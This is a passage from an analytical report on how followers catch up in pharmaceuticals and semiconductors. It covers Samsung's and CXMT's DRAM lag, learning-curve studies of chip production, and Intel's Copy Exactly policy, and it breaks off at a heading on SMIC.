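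John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, supports the rules, arguing that American companies should not strengthen China's biotechnology industry while laboratories at home stand empty (*Moolenaar*, 2026). Gerrish replies that the rules would cut American companies off from promising drugs and hardly slow China down. The claim about China is plausible as long as licensing stays exempt, because Chinese companies could still earn billions in upfront fees.

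China is considering restrictions of its own. A draft policy would block foreign acquisitions of certain Chinese technologies for cell and gene therapy and for gene-silencing drugs (Liu, 2026, *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*). Governments usually impose export controls on technology they think others would want to copy.

### From following to supplying

A rough timetable for the PD-1 drugs starts with Keytruda's American approval in September 2014. The first Chinese-made PD-1 drug won approval in China 4.3 years later. Ivonescimab won its first Chinese approval after 9.7 years and, having beaten Keytruda on progression-free survival, a second after 10.6. It showed a survival advantage over Keytruda after 12 years, and first beat it in a global trial two months later. An American approval will take longer.

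Akeso did not follow, improve and supply strictly in that order. It became a supplier in 2022, when Summit bought rights to its drug and the trial against Keytruda had barely begun to enrol patients. That was about a year and a half before China approved the drug and almost four years before anyone knew that it helped patients live longer than Keytruda does.

Keytruda was an unusually steady target for followers because it was still part of the standard treatment for lung cancer in 2026. A company that needed ten years to produce something better was therefore still competing with the leading product. Akeso is also exceptional among the more than 150 companies that took part in PD-1 trials in China. It was the most successful follower and took ten to twelve years, while most of the others have not overtaken Keytruda.

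Akeso also still depends on Summit to win approval and sell the drug in the United States. In Yicai Global's *Chinese Innovative Drugs' Int'l Growth, Marketing Still Need Progress*, experts describe Chinese companies' ability to develop and sell drugs globally as weak. By 2026 the best of these companies could design a better drug than the American original but still relied on foreign partners to bring it to the largest market.

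## Company histories of memory-chip makers that caught up

Samsung was about four years behind the leaders when it made its first DRAM chip in 1983, and it did not catch up until about 1990. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, started in 2016 and is still roughly three years behind in standard memory. Chipmakers can sell memory chips without clinical trials or a regulator's approval, so these lags must have other causes.

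### A standard product in numbered generations

Chip makers name each generation of DRAM after the number of bits one chip stores, so a 64K chip stores about 64,000 bits and a 1M chip about a million. According to the Computer History Museum's *MOS DRAMs Replace Magnetic Core Arrays*, capacity quadrupled about every three years for three decades. The 4K chip arrived in 1973, the 16K in 1976 and the 64K in 1979, so a follower with a three-year lag was one generation behind.

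Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, describes DRAM as commodity-like. Buyers could replace one company's chip with another's of the same capacity if it met a few specifications. It is therefore easier to tell when a follower has matched the leader in DRAM than in drugs, where a second drug may be a different molecule. But two chips of equal capacity can differ in quality and cost. When Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese makers in 1980, the best American maker's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese maker's.

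### Samsung's gap at each generation

No regulator records the first chip of each generation, so the dates come from company histories and later accounts. FAB's *From Tokyo to the memory crown*, an online history, compares Samsung's first working sample of each chip with the industry leader's. Innovation and Economic Analysis' *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009) gives smaller gaps, measured against Japanese pioneers, but does not state exactly which events it compares. The table uses FAB's dates and gaps, with other estimates in the last column.

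| Chip | Samsung's first working sample | Gap between first samples | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | December 1983 | about 4 years | 4 years |
| 256K | October 1984 | about 3 years | 2 years |
| 1M | July 1986 | about 2 years | 1 year |
| 4M | February 1988 | about 1 year | 6 months to 1 year |
| 16M | September 1990 | none | slightly behind in samples, first in mass production |
| 64M | 1992 | Samsung first | Samsung first |
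| 256M | 1994 | Samsung first | Samsung first |

The four-year gap at 64K is the best-supported figure. The first 64K chips appeared in 1979 and Samsung's first samples in December 1983. Moon's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle* also gives four years. The gap is about five years if measured to Samsung's market entry, which Kim's *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics* (1997) dates to September 1984.

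For the 1M chip, FAB and Innovation and Economic Analysis both date Samsung's working sample to July 1986, but put its lag behind the leader at two years and one year respectively. They must use different dates for the leader, though neither gives one. One may count from a laboratory prototype and the other from a more finished chip.

The estimates for the 4M chip vary even more. ETRI's *Jump to becoming the World's Greatest Semiconductor Superpower*, an account by the research institute that coordinated South Korea's national 4M project, describes the Korean chip as a year late. But it dates the project's success to February 1989, a year after Samsung's first sample, and says American and Japanese companies had prototypes in 1985, more than two years before that sample. The six-month estimate presumably compares chips closer to production.

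Shin reports that Toshiba had a sample of the 16M chip in 1989, slightly before Samsung, and that Toshiba's sample ran much faster. In 1991, however, Samsung became the first company to mass-produce the chip.

Samsung's later firsts were samples, which can precede a product by years. Innovation and Economic Analysis credits the company with the first 1-gigabit chip in 1996, while the Computer History Museum dates the arrival of such chips to 2000. Similarly, Samsung announced the first fully working example of a 256M chip in August 1994 (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

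Companies' claims to have been first need checking. In its corporate history, Samsung (2012) calls its 256K chip the industry's first, but also names Intel, Fujitsu and NEC among the few companies that produced one. Outside accounts put Samsung two or three years behind at that point.

The sources agree on the trend, though they can differ by a year or more on a single chip. At three years per generation, Samsung's gap fell from about one and a third generations to zero in seven years. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992 and the largest maker of all memory chips a year later.

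### Working on two generations at once

Japanese companies caught up with American ones a decade before Samsung did. At first they worked on whichever chip the Americans had just introduced. When they had nearly matched the 1K chip, the Americans moved on to the 4K, and the same thing happened with the 4K and the 16K. In the late 1970s the Japanese companies began to develop the 16K and 64K chips together. They had a 64K chip in 1979, at almost the same time as the Americans.

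A follower that develops two generations of chips at once can catch up because it starts the second one earlier. Suppose the leader and the follower each need three years to develop a chip, and the leader finishes a new one every three years. A follower that waits for each chip to appear before starting work on it will always be three years behind. If it works on the current chip and the next one during the same three years, it finishes the next one at the same time as the leader. It has to pay for two projects at once, but only until it has caught up.

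Samsung repeated the method with the 4M and 16M chips. It later began work on the 64M and 256M chips before its factories had produced any 16M chips.

### Designs, engineers and a factory

Samsung bought much of what it needed for its first chips. According to Okuyama's *半導体の歴史* (2014), it acquired the circuit patterns for the 64K and 256K chips from the American company Micron. Sharp, a Japanese company, supplied a production process and the technology for manufacturing 16K chips. FAB puts the price of the Micron design at a few million dollars. By the end of 1984, Samsung had invested 156.5 billion won (roughly $200 million) in its new plant at Giheung, according to figures in 주 (2019), so the design cost a few per cent as much as the plant.

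Samsung built the plant in six months, when two to three years was normal, according to Moon. That saved at least a year and a half, or half a DRAM generation. Samsung also had a few hundred trained workers from an older plant at Bucheon, which made simpler chips for televisions and household appliances, as FAB describes.

To gain more advanced skills, Samsung opened a subsidiary in San Jose, California, and recruited Korean-American engineers from companies such as Intel and Fairchild. The subsidiary developed its own version of the 256K chip in parallel with the team in Korea. Running two teams cost more but reduced the time Samsung would lose if one failed.

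Engineers who returned from the United States later led several of Samsung's most important projects. Han's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success* describes a former IBM researcher who joined in 1985 and worked on the 16M chip, and a Stanford researcher who joined a few years later and developed the 256M chip. By hiring such engineers, Samsung gained years of experience it had not paid for.

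### Know-how that companies had to learn

Buying a design did not guarantee that a company could mass-produce the chip. Hyundai, another large Korean group, entered the memory business in 1983 with SRAM, a more difficult kind of memory, to avoid competing with the Japanese in DRAM. Faults in its own chip design kept the yield, the share of chips that work, too low until the end of 1985. Hyundai then switched to DRAM and bought designs from Vitelic, a small American company. Its yield on the 256K chip stayed below 30%, and Kim reports that the design was not suited to mass production.

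Hyundai learned more by manufacturing 256K chips for Texas Instruments, which it did from 1986. The work gave it practice in running the process, and income while it struggled with its own chips. By 1988, when it first made a profit, it had the best yield of the Korean chip makers. The third Korean entrant, Goldstar, did not commit to DRAM until 1989. It mastered production relatively easily with engineers recruited from abroad and technology from Hitachi, a longtime partner.

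Equipment accounts for little of the difference between these companies. Korean chip makers imported 97% of their equipment in 1989, much of it from suppliers that also served their rivals. They could not import the experience of adjusting hundreds of production steps until most chips worked. Kim argues that each company builds up this knowledge in its own factories and that it is hard to transfer.

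Samsung organised its staff to learn quickly. Shin describes how design and production engineers worked together from the start of a project, so they found manufacturing problems before production began. When yields fell, Samsung's engineers investigated perhaps five likely causes at once, while engineers elsewhere usually checked them one at a time. In 2001 the company reached a yield of nearly 80% in the first full production run on a new line.

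This kind of know-how can still spread when employees change companies. A senior Samsung engineer joined Hynix in 2001 and introduced Samsung's production methods there, which Shin considers crucial to Hynix's recovery a few years later. Shin's evidence comes largely from interviews with company insiders and from Samsung's own data, so it may overstate management's role. The account of Hyundai's poor results with designs it bought is more convincing, because companies have little reason to invent failures.

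### Investment through the slump of 1985

Samsung entered the market just before prices collapsed. A 64K chip sold for about $3 in mid-1984 and $0.30 a year later. By the end of 1986, Samsung's accumulated losses on chips were about $250 million according to Kim. According to FAB, they were more than $300 million and exceeded the chip business's equity. A company that made only memory chips would probably have gone bankrupt.

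Samsung survived because it belonged to a chaebol, a family-controlled group of companies in many industries. Profits from telecommunications and consumer electronics paid for the chip business. In 1984 and 1985, Samsung invested three times as much in chips as it earned from selling them. The government gave little help at this stage, and a public research institute had advised it that only a much larger and richer country could support a semiconductor industry.

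Samsung continued to invest more heavily than its rivals, with capital spending on chips averaging 40% of revenue from 1987 to 1992, about twice the industry average. Japanese companies had similarly outspent American ones in the 1970s, investing 17.8% of sales compared with the Americans' 12%.

Samsung also paid less for equipment by investing in a downturn. Chip makers produce many chips at once on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. In Shin's figures, a plant for 8-inch wafers normally costs 1.4 times as much as one for 6-inch wafers and is 1.8 times as productive, so it needs 22% less investment per unit of output. Samsung bought its 8-inch equipment during a recession, when suppliers offered large discounts, and paid only 1.2 times the cost of a 6-inch plant, which cut its investment per unit of output by a third.

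Samsung also benefited from its rivals' mistakes. By the late 1980s, the storage cells no longer fitted on the flat surface of a chip, so engineers had to dig trenches for them or stack them in layers. Toshiba and NEC, then the two largest makers, chose trenches. Their yields fell, and they had to switch to stacking midway through development. Samsung had chosen stacking from the start, although its engineers disagreed about it.

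In 1986, after American complaints that Japanese companies were selling DRAM too cheaply, the United States and Japan signed a trade agreement that effectively set a minimum price. The price of a 256K chip, which would normally have kept falling, rose slightly over the next three years. Korean companies could then recover their earlier investments, and Han reports that Samsung's chip business became profitable in 1987. Hyundai, Goldstar and several Taiwanese companies benefited from the same high prices without overtaking Samsung, so the agreement may have been necessary for Samsung's success but does not fully explain it.

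### Memory makers that failed or fell back

Histories of catching up are mostly about companies that succeeded. Most other DRAM makers have left the business. Shin counts only two changes of leadership in more than five decades of the semiconductor industry, from the United States to Japan and from Japan to South Korea.

Intel and most other American makers gave up DRAM in the 1980s. NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM businesses in 2000 to form Elpida, which later took over Mitsubishi's memory business. Elpida went bankrupt, and Micron bought it in 2013. The German maker Qimonda, which had grown out of Siemens, went bankrupt in January 2009.

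Of the three Korean entrants of the 1980s, only Samsung took the lead. The other two merged their chip businesses into Hynix, which nearly failed after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and struggled to find a buyer until the SK group acquired it in 2012. It is now SK Hynix, the second-largest DRAM maker.

Some of these companies had the advantages that historians use to explain Samsung's success. Hitachi and NEC belonged to large groups that could cover their losses, and Hitachi also chose stacking. Qimonda had thousands of patents and experienced engineers. Hyundai kept investing through the same slump as Samsung. These advantages did not ensure success, though they may well be necessary. Samsung, which took seven years to go from first sample to parity, was an exceptionally successful follower, so a typical entrant would probably take longer or never catch up.

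### CXMT's purchase of a bankrupt rival's knowledge

By 2016, three companies dominated DRAM: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. That year, the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the Chinese city of Hefei founded CXMT. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces CXMT's technology to Qimonda, a German company. CXMT licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents in 2019, and its leaders have mentioned 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

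The patents themselves were cheap. Their previous buyer paid about €30 million in 2015 for some 7,000 patents and applications, whereas CXMT had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan (roughly $5 billion) even after its first annual profit in 2025. Hefei's investment companies provided 80% of the money for the first phase and kept supporting CXMT through nearly a decade of losses. Weak DRAM prices caused some of those losses, so the total is only a rough measure of what it cost to learn to make the chips.

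CXMT also hired people who knew what the documents left out. One of them, former Qimonda vice-president Karl-Heinz Kuesters, could explain which design choices to keep and how to turn a laboratory cell into a product. Others came from American, Korean and Taiwanese companies. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. If the charges are true, some of CXMT's progress depended on stolen trade secrets, and a follower without them would have taken longer.

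Money and government support have not been enough for every Chinese entrant. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* cites a Citrini Research analysis saying that the Chinese government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with three other companies, JHICC, Swaysure and XMC. These companies would have little need for CXMT's technology if their own were competitive.

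### CXMT's lag in standard memory

The most common estimate of CXMT's lag comes from TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs*, which puts the company three years behind its three larger rivals. TechInsights, an analysis company, found a new CXMT chip in a memory module on sale. The chip stored 16 gigabits and used DDR5, the current standard for computer memory. The rivals had begun mass production of such chips in 2021, according to Electronics360, so the estimate measures the time from their mass production to the appearance of CXMT's chip in shops.

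Estimates in generations vary more. The South China Morning Post puts CXMT about one generation behind, because CXMT's largest DDR5 chip stores 24 gigabits and its rivals' store 32. In a CNBC report reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the analyst Rolf Bulk said CXMT was two to three generations behind. Bulk may be counting generations of manufacturing process instead of chip capacity. Asia News Network's *Korea's memory fortress under pressure as China advances* reports that Chinese companies mainly use an older process, which makes chips that consume more power and cost more.

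A DRAM generation is also no longer a reliable unit of time. Capacity doubled twice every three years until about 2000. In the roughly 25 years since, it has doubled only five times, from 1 gigabit to 32 gigabits per chip. The number of technical standards also grew, from about ten in the early 1990s to about 330 for a single type of DRAM by the end of that decade. Shin argues that this favoured the leaders, who helped write the standards and knew about them earlier.

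The table compares CXMT with its three larger rivals. The market shares come from Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Front-Runner CXMT Emerges as a DRAM Powerhouse* (2026), and the capacity and cost estimates come from Wang and colleagues.

| | CXMT | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16-gigabit DDR5 chips | on sale by early 2025 | mass production in 2021 | mass production in 2021 | mass production in 2021 |
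| Largest DDR5 chip | 24 gigabits | 32 gigabits | 32 gigabits | 32 gigabits |
| Share of DRAM revenue, early 2026 | 8% | 38% | 29% | 22% |
| Wafers per month, end of 2026 | 350,000 | 720,000 | 595,000 | 385,000 |
| Cost per bit of DDR5 | over 30% higher than the others | – | – | – |

CXMT will soon have almost as much wafer capacity as Micron, but it gets fewer bits from each wafer. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT had about 13% of the world's DRAM capacity in 2025 and shipped 9% of the bits.

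The three-year lag measures how long ago CXMT's rivals reached its current level, and CXMT may need more than three years to reach where they are now. DIGITIMES reported in early 2025 that samples from CXMT's next process should arrive in the second half of 2026, but that yields could be a problem. The most advanced DRAM requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which export controls keep out of China. Kim Yang-paeng of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade told Financial News that the lack of EUV equipment was the biggest constraint on CXMT, and that the gap could close faster if the company gained access to it.

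Samsung never faced such a restriction. It became the largest DRAM maker nine years after making its first DRAM chip, while CXMT, ten years after its founding, is the fourth largest. But the restriction may not explain the whole difference, since Shin argues that catching up had already become harder in the 1990s.

### High-bandwidth memory

CXMT is further behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips. AI processors need it because it supplies data very quickly. By July 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix were supplying HBM4 to customers such as Nvidia and had shipped samples of its successor, HBM4E. CXMT had reportedly supplied Huawei with samples of the much older HBM3, and observers did not expect it to mass-produce the next generation, HBM3E, before 2027.

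Later reports seem to disagree about whether CXMT has begun to make HBM3E. 신 (2026), in *턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년*, reported in September that production had started. At the end of October, Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, still described it as planned. Both could be right if CXMT has made only trial quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this kind of production, which starts before a company's process is fully ready. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

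고 (2026), in *중CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차*, puts CXMT's yield on HBM3E at 20% to 30%, up to 50 percentage points below SK Hynix's. A company with a 25% yield must make four units to get one that works, compared with one and a third at a 75% yield, so the lower yield alone triples the manufacturing cost of each working unit.

Estimates of the lag in HBM range from three to five years. TechNews' *中國全力發展 HBM，長鑫存儲與三星、SK 海力士技術落差縮小至三年* (2026) cites a Korean newspaper's figure of about three years, while 신 gives three to five years for yield and performance. Measured in generations, the estimated lag fell from at least two in July to one in September. Most of that change probably comes from using CXMT's HBM3E for the comparison instead of its HBM3, since the company can hardly have gained a whole generation in six weeks.

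### The memory shortage of 2026

Demand from AI data centres has made all kinds of memory scarce. The three largest makers have moved production towards HBM and other expensive products, and CXMT has supplied more of the ordinary DRAM that Chinese customers need. Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 3% to 8% in a year, and it went public in July 2026.

CXMT's profits come more from high prices than from better technology. In the first quarter of 2026, its shipments rose 11% from the previous quarter, while its average price rose 57%. Its revenue for the quarter was $7.3 billion, compared with $8.6 billion for all of 2025, and its operating margin was about 70%. Buyers paid CXMT only 5% to 10% less than they paid its rivals.

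The shortage has helped CXMT much as the minimum prices of 1986 helped Samsung. CXMT can now pay for new factories and research from its own sales. But it has less commercial reason to make HBM, because ordinary DRAM currently earns a higher margin. Wang and colleagues estimate that only 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to about 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, partly because of government pressure.

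CXMT's higher costs would matter more if prices fell. Suppose a given amount of memory costs its rivals $1.00 to make and CXMT $1.30. At a price of $4.00, all of them would make large profits. At $1.20, the rivals would still make money but CXMT would lose ten cents on every sale, so CXMT would again depend on savings or investors willing to cover its losses.

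## Production statistics on learning and know-how in chip plants

Samsung's history suggests that a chip maker catches up by gaining experience. Economists have used records of chip shipments and prices from many companies to estimate how quickly a company's costs fall as it produces more, and how much its rivals benefit.

### The learning curve

The learning curve is a formula that links cost to experience:

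unit cost = a × (cumulative output)^−b

Cumulative output is everything the company has made of that product so far. The constant a is the cost when cumulative output equals one, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of output multiplies the cost by 2^−b. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, 2^−b is 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

Suppose a company has made one million chips, and each now costs $10 to make. The cost will be $8 at two million, $6.40 at four million and $5.12 at eight million. Each saving is smaller than the last and takes twice as many chips to achieve.

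A follower that has made one million chips has almost twice the cost per chip of a leader that has made eight million. If each company then makes another eight million, the follower's cost per chip is only about 20% higher, because its experience has grown ninefold while the leader's has doubled.

In chip making, most of this learning shows up as a higher yield. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that up to 90% of a new chip's early copies may be faulty, and that this share can later fall below 10%. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip by eight ninths, about as much as ten doublings of output on a 20% learning curve.

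### Shipments of 32 memory-chip makers

For years, people in the industry said that chip costs fell by 28% with each doubling of output. The US Commerce Department had calculated this figure from 1964–1975 average prices in a Morgan Stanley newsletter. The calculation combined all kinds of chips and could not separate a company's own learning from its rivals'.

Irwin and Klenow had much better data. The consulting firm Dataquest supplied them with quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM from the 4K to the 16M chip. Dataquest had no figures on costs, so they inferred each company's cost from the market price and its market share:

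cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The formula assumes each company chooses its output knowing that more chips will lower the price. The 1.8 means a 1% price cut raises total sales by 1.8%. If a chip sells for $10, a company with 18% of the market has an inferred cost of $9. This cost is net of the future savings the company expects from the extra experience. Irwin and Klenow also tried 1.4 and 2.2, which hardly changed the estimated speed of learning.

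They then estimated how much a rival's output adds to a company's experience:

experience = own output + α × output of rivals at home + γ × output of rivals abroad

A company would learn only from its own production if α and γ were zero, and as much from a rival's chip as from its own if both were one. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, so a company learned more than three times as much from one of its own chips as from a rival's. Each doubling of experience cut costs by 20% on average, and by 14% to 29% depending on the chip.

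α and γ are nearly equal, which means that knowledge spread between companies in different countries about as easily as between companies in the same country. Japanese companies also learned no faster from experience than others, although some observers had attributed their success to faster learning.

Even if each chip a rival makes adds only 0.3 times as much to a company's experience as one of its own, rivals' output can matter more than the company's own because there is so much of it. If one company has made 10 million chips and the rest of the world has made 90 million, the company's experience is equivalent to making 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 million chips. A newcomer that has made none starts with the equivalent of 0.3 × 100 = 30 million, so its costs are only about 7% higher than the company's. Without spillovers, a newcomer would still have more than twice the company's costs after making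 its first million chips.

The 7% leaves out lasting differences between companies, such as better engineers or earlier research, which the model treats separately from experience. It therefore applies to the rare newcomer that is as capable as its rival in everything but experience.

The effects of experience and time on costs are also hard to separate, because experience accumulates over time. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to change steadily over time for other reasons, the average learning rate fell only to 18%. But the estimated rate fell from 18% to 1% for the 1M chip and rose from 19% to 32% for the 4M chip. The average is therefore more reliable than the estimate for any single generation.

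### A new start with each generation

Irwin and Klenow also tested whether making one generation of DRAM lowered a company's costs in the next. They found a sizable effect in only two of seven cases, from the 4K chip to the 16K and from the 256K to the 1M.

Because little production know-how carries over between chip generations, a latecomer has a reason to skip the current generation and enter with the next. Its rivals have already made millions of the current chip, and the price has fallen. Nobody has made the next chip yet, so the leader's long production record gives it little advantage there. Seven companies entered the DRAM market with the 64K chip while five left, and four more entered with the 256K chip while three left.

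The leading company also changed often. *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008) lists the first company to sell each generation of chip. From the 1K to the 4M chip, no company was first twice in a row. Samsung then led from the 128M chip onwards. Irwin and Klenow's data stop in 1992, before these later generations. Production experience may have carried over better between them, or Samsung may have stayed ahead for other reasons, such as its heavy investment.

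Samsung's earlier progress is also hard to explain if each generation was a completely new start, because Samsung should then have been able to catch up at the 256K chip. Instead, it needed several generations. The likely explanation is that Irwin and Klenow measured costs after a company had begun to ship, while Samsung's lag was in reaching a first working sample, which takes design and process development skills that can build up over several generations.

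Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, also found some carry-over. Companies with production experience in one generation of technology were more likely to adopt the next, but experience with older generations made no detectable difference. The study looked at whether companies adopted a process, not what it cost to run, so the experience may still have saved them little money.

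### Engineers, defects and poor starts

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, concluded that learning results from deliberate work to improve yields. Costs therefore don't fall automatically as output grows, though a learning curve can give that impression. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry*, describe an earlier version of this research in more detail.

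The data came from individual factories in a University of California, Berkeley, study and included the number of defects per square centimetre of silicon. Defects fell faster when managers assigned more engineers to experiments and problem-solving, even at the same volume of production. A follower with enough skilled engineers can therefore learn faster than its output alone would suggest. However, Hatch and Mowery found that new processes slowed improvement in a factory's existing ones by drawing engineers away.

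Factories that began a new process with many defects struggled to catch up with those that began with few, especially when the process was close to the technological frontier. Appleyard and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the newest processes takes time to spread through technical journals and engineers who change jobs.

They also estimated the cost of low yields, using eight processes for making the 4M chip. If a fifth of the chips fail, each working chip costs 25% more. A chip in their sample cost about $15 before counting failures. One early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per working chip than the producer with the best yields. The differences narrowed over time but had not disappeared after three years.

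A company could lose more by delaying a launch to perfect its process than by launching with poor yields, because prices fell so quickly after a new chip appeared.

Good yields did not guarantee commercial success either. Chuma and Hashimoto cite a survey from the early 1990s in which Japanese factories still had better yields than American ones but took longer to process each wafer and delivered on time less often. Japan's share of the DRAM market fell from over 70% around 1990 to about 10% by the mid-2000s.

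### Foundries since 2004

Most of this evidence comes from companies that designed and made their own memory chips. Many logic chips now come from foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2024 working paper) estimates learning in foundries using 17,089 responses to a survey of their customers from 2004 to 2019. The survey recorded the price and technical features of each order. The estimates exclude memory chips.

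The estimated learning rate depends heavily on which production counts as experience. If foundries learn only from their own output of the same technology, costs fall by 4.5% with each doubling of that output. Including a foundry's experience with other technologies raises the estimate to 12.4%, and also including the output of foreign foundries raises it to 22.3%.

A country's own price history can understate how much it has learned about making chips, because it may have learned from other countries before it entered the market. Taiwan and Japan introduced chips made with the 90-nanometre process at high prices, which then fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. That low starting price makes sense if China had already learned from Taiwan and Japan, even though its slow price decline alone would suggest it learned very little. Other follower countries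 show the same pattern in the next group of processes.

A low starting price could have other causes. Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for wages, for chip features and for subsidies that stayed constant over time. They say they cannot rule out subsidies concentrated in the first years of production, but they think these are unlikely to explain a pattern that appears in so many countries.

The table compares their estimates with those of Irwin and Klenow.

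| | Irwin and Klenow | Goldberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Products | DRAM, 4K to 16M | chips other than memory, made by foundries |
| Period | 1974–1992 | 2004–2019 |
| Fall in cost per doubling of experience | 20% | 22% |
| Value of a foreign rival's chip, if one's own is worth 1 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Value of experience with other generations | 0.36 and 0.13 in two cases, little or uncertain in five | 0.18 |

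The two studies find similar learning rates but disagree about how much a company learns from foreign rivals. In the earlier example, where one company has made 10 million chips and the rest of the world 90 million, the newcomer's costs were 7% higher. With Goldberg and colleagues' estimates, they would be about 19% higher, not counting anything either company had learned from other technologies. This may be because foundries make many different chips, while DRAM makers all produced nearly the same one and could more easily apply a rival's experience.

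Differences in how the factories work could also explain why the studies disagree about carry-over. Appleyard and colleagues found that foundries tended to change their processes in small, frequent steps and fit new products to the existing process. DRAM makers changed much more at once, and had most of their serious problems with the first chip of each generation. Experience should therefore carry over better in a foundry.

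Goldberg and colleagues suggest that knowledge reaches other countries through customers who use several foundries, and through equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML, which can apply what they learn at one foundry at another. Licensing, joint research and hiring may also contribute. All of these channels depend on someone's willingness to share, and governments can restrict them. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They argue that this helps explain why China has struggled to reach the frontier despite policies similar to those of South Korea and Taiwan.

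### What prices and shipments leave out

Both sets of estimates rely on costs inferred from prices, which can change for reasons unrelated to learning. Japanese companies cut DRAM output after the 1986 US-Japan trade agreement. In Irwin and Klenow's model, this looked like a roughly 25% rise in the cost of making 64K and 256K chips, although nothing suggests the factories had become less efficient.

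A company may also set low prices to gain production experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that chips from Taiwan, where TSMC is the dominant foundry, would typically have cost about 9% more if the seller had ignored the future benefits of learning. Their model includes this motive, but its estimated size depends on their assumptions about how companies compete.

A better chip design can also look like learning. Chuma and Hashimoto report that NEC's 1996 16M chip took up 71% of the area of its 1991 version. Micron's 1997 chip took up only 20% of that area, so about three and a half times as many fitted on a wafer as of NEC's 1996 chip. Micron's cost per chip would have fallen sharply even if its factories had run no better than before.

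Another problem with foundry prices is that two foundries could charge the same price per wafer while one delivered far fewer working chips. Customers pay for wafers and bear part of the risk that some chips will not work. One contract with TSMC guaranteed a yield (the share of chips that work) of only 65% on the first 300 wafers. Goldberg and colleagues have yield data only for 2005 to 2008, in four broad bands. They know which country each wafer was made in, but not which company made it, so they treat each country as a single producer.

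For estimating imitation lags, the most important gap in these data is that they include a company only once it sells chips. A company that spent five years failing to reach a usable yield would leave no record. Irwin and Klenow repeated their analysis using only companies that produced continuously and got almost the same results, which suggests that companies leaving the market did not distort the results. But that check also omits companies that never sold a chip, so the estimates describe how quickly existing producers improve and not how long an outsider needs to start producing.

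### Intel's difficulty in copying its own factories

Outsiders lack tacit knowledge, among other things. Appleyard and colleagues describe a process of more than 100 main steps and hundreds of individual operations, many of which rest on "art and know-how rather than science". An engineer may know that a machine works at a certain setting without knowing why, or which other machines a change to that setting would affect.

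Intel had this problem between its own factories. Craig Barrett, its former chairman, recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that six Intel factories nominally used the same technology, but each had its own equipment and recipes. Moving a product from one to another was "next to impossible". Barrett, who then ran manufacturing, decided that every factory would be the same, and he made clear that the 21 managers at the meeting could not outvote him.

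China Daily (2006) reported that under Intel's "Copy Exactly" policy, engineers copied even the colour of workers' gloves and the type of fluorescent lights. Employees from around the world spent more than a year at a development laboratory in Oregon, each learning a small part of the new process before taking it back to their own factory.

Copying everything makes sense if nobody knows which details matter. The economist David Mowery noted in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) that Intel copied even the length of pipes because it did not completely understand the process.

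Hatch and Mowery's statistics show that other companies had the same difficulty as Intel. Companies introduced new processes more successfully if the development laboratory and the factory had identical equipment and were close together. Some of what engineers learned in the laboratory applied only there, so they had to learn it again in the factory. However, IBM engineers quoted by Irwin and Klenow reported in 1982 that yield improvements spread very quickly between their plants in Vermont and Germany.

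Intel's staff could learn from the original machines, documents and engineers. A rival would have few of these, but its task is easier in one respect because its process only has to work, not match the original. The spillovers in the production data could come from knowledge that is easier to transfer, such as better equipment and published methods, rather than from adjustments specific to each factory.

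Even knowledge that is not secret can take years to put into practice. In the mid-1980s, when Japanese companies were much better at manufacturing, Intel sent planeloads of staff to tour their factories. After about two years, Barrett recalls, they concluded that the Japanese were just applying statistical methods and engineering discipline consistently, and that nothing they did was very sophisticated or secret. Intel then trained the whole company in those methods, and its manufacturing had improved dramatically by about 1990.

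## Chip teardowns and the lag of China's logic-chip makers

SMIC, China's largest foundry, publishes no roadmap for its most advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them by buying Huawei's phones and taking the processors apart. Their measurements put SMIC about five years behind TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that leads the industry, and show no sign that the gap is closing. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, but SMIC was at least four years behind before the controls began.

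### How a teardown dates a process

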